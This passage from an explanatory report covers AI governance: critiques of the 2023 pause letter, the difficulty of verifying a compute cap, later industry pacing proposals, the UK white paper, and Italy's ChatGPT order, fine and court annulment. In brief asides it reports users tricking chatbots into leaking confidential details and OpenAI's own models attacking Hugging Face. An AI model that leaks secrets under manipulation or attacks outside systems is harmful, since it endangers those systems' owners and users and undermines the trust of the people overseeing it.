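Other critics thought the institute had picked the wrong dangers. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote it with colleagues, objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harm to what people and companies do with AI now, and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

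Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger in the letter, they named one that already existed. The institute feared a flood of AI-generated propaganda, but they argued that propaganda is harder to spread than to write, and that people more often run into trouble by trusting careless output. The news site CNET, for example, had found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted by an automated tool. In response to the institute's fear of losing control of civilisation, they pointed out that users were already tricking chatbots into leaking confidential details. They added that exaggerating what the models could do flattered the companies and gave them an excuse to keep their models closed.

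The letter's critics were right that a pause on training does nothing for people whom existing products already harm. They also claimed that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and makes them harder to address, but they offered little evidence for this. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that the two concerns were compatible and listed the institute's support for measures against present harms, including the EU's AI Act. The interviews with signatories support this reply, since many of them cared mainly about the problems the critics accused the institute of ignoring. The letter also did not stop the Garante from acting on personal data that same week.

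Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that containment would fail. Language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how had spread, and a version of LLaMA comparable to GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. This is a strong argument against recalling models people already have, but a weaker one against pausing the next generation, which only a few companies could then afford to train. They also wrote that bigger models were no longer the main source of progress, and favoured regulating products instead. Their claim about bigger models was premature in March 2023, but it looks better now that so much improvement comes after the main training run.

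### Could anyone have checked?

A pause that nobody can verify mostly restrains the honest. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" describes what a model can do, which its developer learns for certain only after training it, whereas the pause had to bind before training began. The institute's answer was to use compute as a proxy and set a threshold. The compute in a run is roughly

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t$$

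where $n$ is the number of chips, $s$ the peak number of operations each can do per second, $u$ the fraction of that peak they reach in practice, and $t$ the time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of $3 \times 10^{14}$, at 40% of that peak for 100 days, perform about $10^{25}$ operations.

An inspector with a data centre's records could have made that estimate, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's supercomputers, presumably could have too. Outsiders could not, because OpenAI had withheld the figures for GPT-4. Verification was therefore possible in principle, but it required the laboratories' cooperation or a government able to demand the figures. The institute did ask for large pools of compute to be tracked, but only as one of the rules to be worked out alongside the pause, so the pause would have needed inspectors who did not yet exist.

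A fixed compute cap would also have become less effective as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, the cap has to halve each year to hold ability steady. Yudkowsky allowed for this by proposing a cap that would fall over time. The institute proposed no such adjustment, though it would have mattered less over six months.

Competition was another obstacle to a pause. The institute said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they cannot control. But even if everyone had complied, OpenAI could not have trained anything stronger than GPT-4, while every laboratory behind it could have kept training up to that level. A company that doubted its competitors would comply had even more reason to refuse. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who had signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec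 that a pause was unlikely partly because companies did not trust one another to keep it.

The institute pointed to genetic engineering, where scientists halted some experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. That precedent shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, but those scientists did not have billions of dollars of investment and a product race depending on their next experiment.

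### What happened to the idea of a pause

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but presented this as the company's existing plan. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

In October 2025 the institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement was much closer to Yudkowsky's position than the 2023 letter had been, because it had no six-month limit and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to build superintelligence. But it did not include any means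 of enforcement, the part of Yudkowsky's plan that had lost him the most support.

By 2026 the companies themselves were discussing a slowdown. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. Willison (2026) gives 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that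 they were asking to prepare the means of slowing down, not to slow down yet.

In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a common pacing framework. That month Amodei argued for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk responded favourably.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, later proposed federal legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A "speed limit" would make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

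| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or failing them governments |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Allied states, by force if necessary |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Not specified |
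| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Tools still to be developed internationally |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger model to build the next; training judged too risky | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for the wait | The US government |

The proposals from inside the industry are closer to the rules the institute wanted drawn up during its pause than to the pause itself. They also address AI doing much of the work of building better AI, which hardly existed in March 2023.

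Laboratories have since stopped some training, but on their own terms. OpenAI paused for two weeks in 2026 after its own models attacked Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay at Anthropic. Neither was the joint, verifiable halt that the institute had asked for. The obstacle is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios article's title, in which each side would be better off if all held back, but does better for itself by carrying on, whatever the others do.

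David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In September he had told the laboratories to slow down if they wished, without asking for anything in return, and had argued for product liability over an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. His suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic was ahead in the race by then, as Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though Karpf's position is very different from Sacks's and favors regulation but not self-policing by the industry. Rich companies can also afford audits and assessments more easily than new ones. But the proposed wait would set the leaders back most, because they have the strongest models to put to work.

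Liability works well for harms that a company can survive and a court can put a price on, such as a leaked database or bad medical advice. It gives much less protection against a disaster whose damages no company could pay, and none against the human extinction Yudkowsky described, because no courts would be left to enforce it.

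## The British white paper and the Italian order against ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute had asked for new regulators, and Yudkowsky for a worldwide ban backed by force. In the same week, two European authorities tried to rely on existing law. In its white paper of 29 March, the British government worried about regulating too early. A day later, Italy's Garante acted because it thought OpenAI was already breaking the rules.

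### Five principles and no new regulator

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, in which ministers set out a policy and invite comments. They proposed five principles for those who build or use AI:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably throughout its life, and those responsible should keep assessing its risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
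- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no legal force, and existing regulators would apply them with the powers they already had. In one of the government's examples, a fictional recruitment firm uses AI to shortlist candidates. The regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies would issue joint guidance on, for instance, how to check the firm's software for bias. The government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a chatbot that answers customers of an online clothes shop would need less supervision than a similar one that helps diagnose patients.

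The government expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, "when parliamentary time allows". This duty would require a regulator to show that it had considered each principle, but the regulator could still decide that its sector needed no action. The duty would not bind companies, and the government said it would not introduce it if the voluntary system worked.

Ministers rejected a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and clash with existing regulators. Instead, a central team in government would check whether the system worked, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, and look out for new risks. It would also use a register to monitor AI risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence, the danger that worried Yudkowsky.

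Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that rushing to legislate would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses". The government also feared that fixed rules would soon be out of date. That fear was reasonable, because the EU had drafted its AI Act before ChatGPT and was struggling to fit chatbots into it.

### The gap for foundation models

Foundation models, such as large language models, are hard to regulate by use because they can be adapted to many uses. According to section 3.3.3 of the white paper, a defect in such a model could quickly affect every product built on it, yet the model itself was unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. A financial regulator can question a bank about its chatbot, but it has no obvious authority over the training run in San Francisco that produced the underlying model.

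The government nevertheless concluded that specific action on foundation models would be "premature". It did not want to hold developers responsible for everything that others might do with their models, or to put the liability on businesses that merely used them, and it left the question for later.

The white paper did suggest one concrete measure, monitoring the compute used in training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size. Compute is much easier to measure than data or talent, and inspectors would have needed the same figures to verify a pause. With a reporting duty, the government would have known who was training the largest models, though not whether those models were dangerous. The government itself said that only a few organisations developed foundation models, so its worry about burdening business hardly applied here. It could have legislated for reporting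 alone and left everything else to the regulators.

### What became of the British approach

Critics mainly objected that nobody would have to follow the principles. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to apply them, and the government conceded that it might need to "intervene further". It also acknowledged that the plan created no new rights or routes to redress. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, added that no regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, and that oversight of policing and education was uneven. The objection is weaker for medicine and finance, where regulators can already withhold approval or impose fines. It is hard to answer for foundation models, because the government had itself described the gap in their regulation but did not close it.

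The most influential part of the plan turned out to be a taskforce on foundation models, which the white paper mentions mainly as a way to build British capability. In November 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. Its staff test leading models for dangerous abilities. When this work began, the laboratories gave them access voluntarily.

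In February 2024 the government kept its principles non-statutory, though it accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI. The Labour government elected that July promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had introduced neither a bill to impose them nor the "due regard" duty, so the "initial" period without legislation had lasted more than two and a half years. Britain had gained a capable public body for testing models, but no general power to stop the release of a model that failed its tests.

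### The leak and the emergency order

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the white paper lists it among the laws that AI developers must obey. The British data protection regulator therefore had powers much like the Garante's. It responded to ChatGPT in early April, after the Garante had issued its order, with eight questions for developers to ask themselves.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts that on 20 March some ChatGPT users had been able to see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in open-source software that fetched stored user data. Requests and replies travelled through queues on shared connections. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, its reply could stay in the queue and go to the next person who made a request. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment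 details, including the last four digits of bank cards, for 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. It took ChatGPT offline and fixed the bug.

According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, the leak and the wide press coverage of ChatGPT prompted the Garante to investigate. It mentioned the leak in its press release, which Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduces, but not in the order itself. The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) rests on broader complaints and works as follows:

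1. Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, acted alone. The authority's rules allow this when a matter is too urgent for its four-member board to meet. The decision lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days.
2. Stanzione used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or for good. He chose a temporary limitation while the Garante investigated.
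3. The limitation applied at once to the data of everyone in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT.
4. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and to answer the complaints. Ignoring the order could bring a fine or, under Italian law, between three months and two years in prison.

Stanzione gave four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not told users, or others whose data it had collected, how it used that data. It had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which breached the duty to keep personal data accurate. OpenAI's terms limited the service to people aged 13 or over, but the company did not check users' ages.

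OpenAI could deal with the first and last of these by changing its website. Establishing a legal basis was much harder. OpenAI had trained its models on text about huge numbers of people who had never dealt with it, so it could not realistically have asked them all for consent, and it had no contract with them. That left legitimate interest, which covers only data that a company needs, and only where people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Stanzione did not explain in the order why OpenAI would fail that test. If OpenAI did fail, most other developers of large language models would have had the same problem, since they too had trained on text from the web.

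Accuracy is difficult because a language model has no entry for a person that could be corrected, the way a company can correct a customer's address. A false statement about someone comes from weights that the model also uses for many other purposes.

### A limit on data and a block on access

Fortune (2023) reported that Italy had "temporarily banned" ChatGPT. Strictly, the Garante had limited the processing of data, and OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, as Liguori and Foco explain. But OpenAI had little choice, because ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing it. The block did not fully meet the order's literal terms, because a user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about somebody in Rome, and nobody knew how to remove the data of everyone in Italy from an already trained network.

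Stanzione said the matter was urgent without explaining why. ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months, OpenAI had already fixed the leak, and the board was able to meet nine days later. The best reason for urgency was the risk to children, which he cited when he extended the limitation to everyone's data, but children had been able to use the service since November. The critics were right that an authority that cuts off a popular service without a hearing should say what harm waiting two weeks would have done.

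The Garante still had a good case for acting. Il Foglio (2023) observed that the Garante had reminded the public that AI was already regulated. People in Italy had rights against OpenAI under existing rules, whatever the EU later decided about its AI Act. The Garante also had no lead regulator to wait for. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, but the Irish authority did not recognise it as the company's EU establishment until February 2024. OpenAI also responded quickly to the order. On 3 April it offered to meet, and two days later its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video.

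In the United States, on the same day as the order, the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4.

### The conditions for coming back

The board ratified the order on 8 April. Three days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The board promised to suspend the limitation once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The table compares the original complaints with the main conditions and the breaches for which the Garante later fined OpenAI.

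| Complaint, March 2023 | Main conditions, April 2023 | Breach fined, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No notice to users or others | Publish a notice about the processing; show it to users in Italy before they sign up or return | Inadequate privacy information |
| No legal basis for training | For users' data, rely on consent or legitimate interest instead of contract; let non-users object too | No proof of having identified a legal basis before processing began |
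| False information about people | Let people have it corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | None |
| No age checks | Ask users' age at once; start introducing real age verification by 30 September | No system for verifying age |

OpenAI also had to run a campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites by 15 May, telling people that it had probably collected their data. The Garante's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) describes the age question as an immediate step. The question was a weak safeguard, since a child could give a false age.

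ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). OpenAI let people throughout Europe object to the use of their data in training, although the Garante had required this only for people connecting from Italy. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people, but offered to erase those statements.

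In four weeks, the Garante had used existing law to improve what OpenAI told people and what it let them refuse, in Italy and well beyond. But it had not asked OpenAI to retrain or withdraw any model, and its condition on legal basis covered only data from users. It left personal data gathered from the web to its investigation, and had not settled whether the company could lawfully train its models as it did.

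### What the block did to programmers' work

The block also let economists see what happens when people suddenly lose a chatbot. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University studied it twice, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Both times they compared the change in Italy with the change over the same days in other European countries:

$$\text{effect} = (I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}) - (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}})$$

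Here $I$ is average output in Italy and $E$ is average output elsewhere. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the countries alike. The method assumes that without the block, output in Italy would have changed as it did elsewhere.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky followed the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Google searches and data on Tor, a network that hides where a user is, showed more people turning to tools to get round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people adapted quickly but lost working time doing so.

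*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used daily data on more than 36,000 users and measured the quality as well as the quantity of their code. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

The second study is the better guide, because a fall of 50% is hard to attribute to the loss of ChatGPT alone. If half of the programmers had been using it and produced as much as the rest, all of those users would have had to stop work completely to halve the average. Two days is also short enough that a local disturbance could easily distort the result. The later finding about beginners is plausible, because they may have been accepting bad code that an experienced programmer would have caught. But Kreitmeir and Raschky could not see who had used ChatGPT before the block or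 who got round it afterwards, so neither study measures the effect on those who lost access. The studies also don't estimate the value of the privacy rights that the Garante was enforcing, so they cannot show whether the order did more good than harm.

### The fine and the judgment

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided on 2 November to fine OpenAI €15 million. It published the decision on 20 December. Besides the breaches in the table, it found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak and had not carried out the information campaign as ordered. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy over the period concerned.

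OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, annulled it on the first, that under the GDPR's one-stop shop rule the case belonged to OpenAI's lead regulator in Ireland and no longer to the Garante. Judge Damiana Colla reasoned as follows:

1. The Garante could lawfully open the case in January 2024, because OpenAI then had no recognised establishment in the EU.
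2. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in Ireland as that establishment.
3. According to a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, a pending case moves to the lead authority when a company gains an EU establishment before the final decision.
4. The Garante had not yet made its final decision, so it should have passed the case to Ireland.

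The Garante replied that the breaches it had fined OpenAI for had ended before February 2024, and that it had sent Ireland the material on the continuing ones. It pointed out that the 2019 opinion was "mainly" about continuing breaches. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that if competence depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breach before it could tell which authority should judge it. Other national authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

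Colla did not examine the other nine grounds, so she did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. She also did not annul the emergency order of March 2023. The GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent temporary measures when another country's authority is leading the case. She mentioned that power as an exception that did not cover the fine.

Her rule is clear and easy to apply, but it lets a company change its regulator in the middle of a case by opening an office. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) see a worse problem, because they doubt that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. If it can't, nobody can. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened one a month before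 the first fine, all those cases might collapse. By contrast, the law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations against OpenAI.

Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point. Digital Policy Alert listed no appeal against the judgment as of 21 November 2026.
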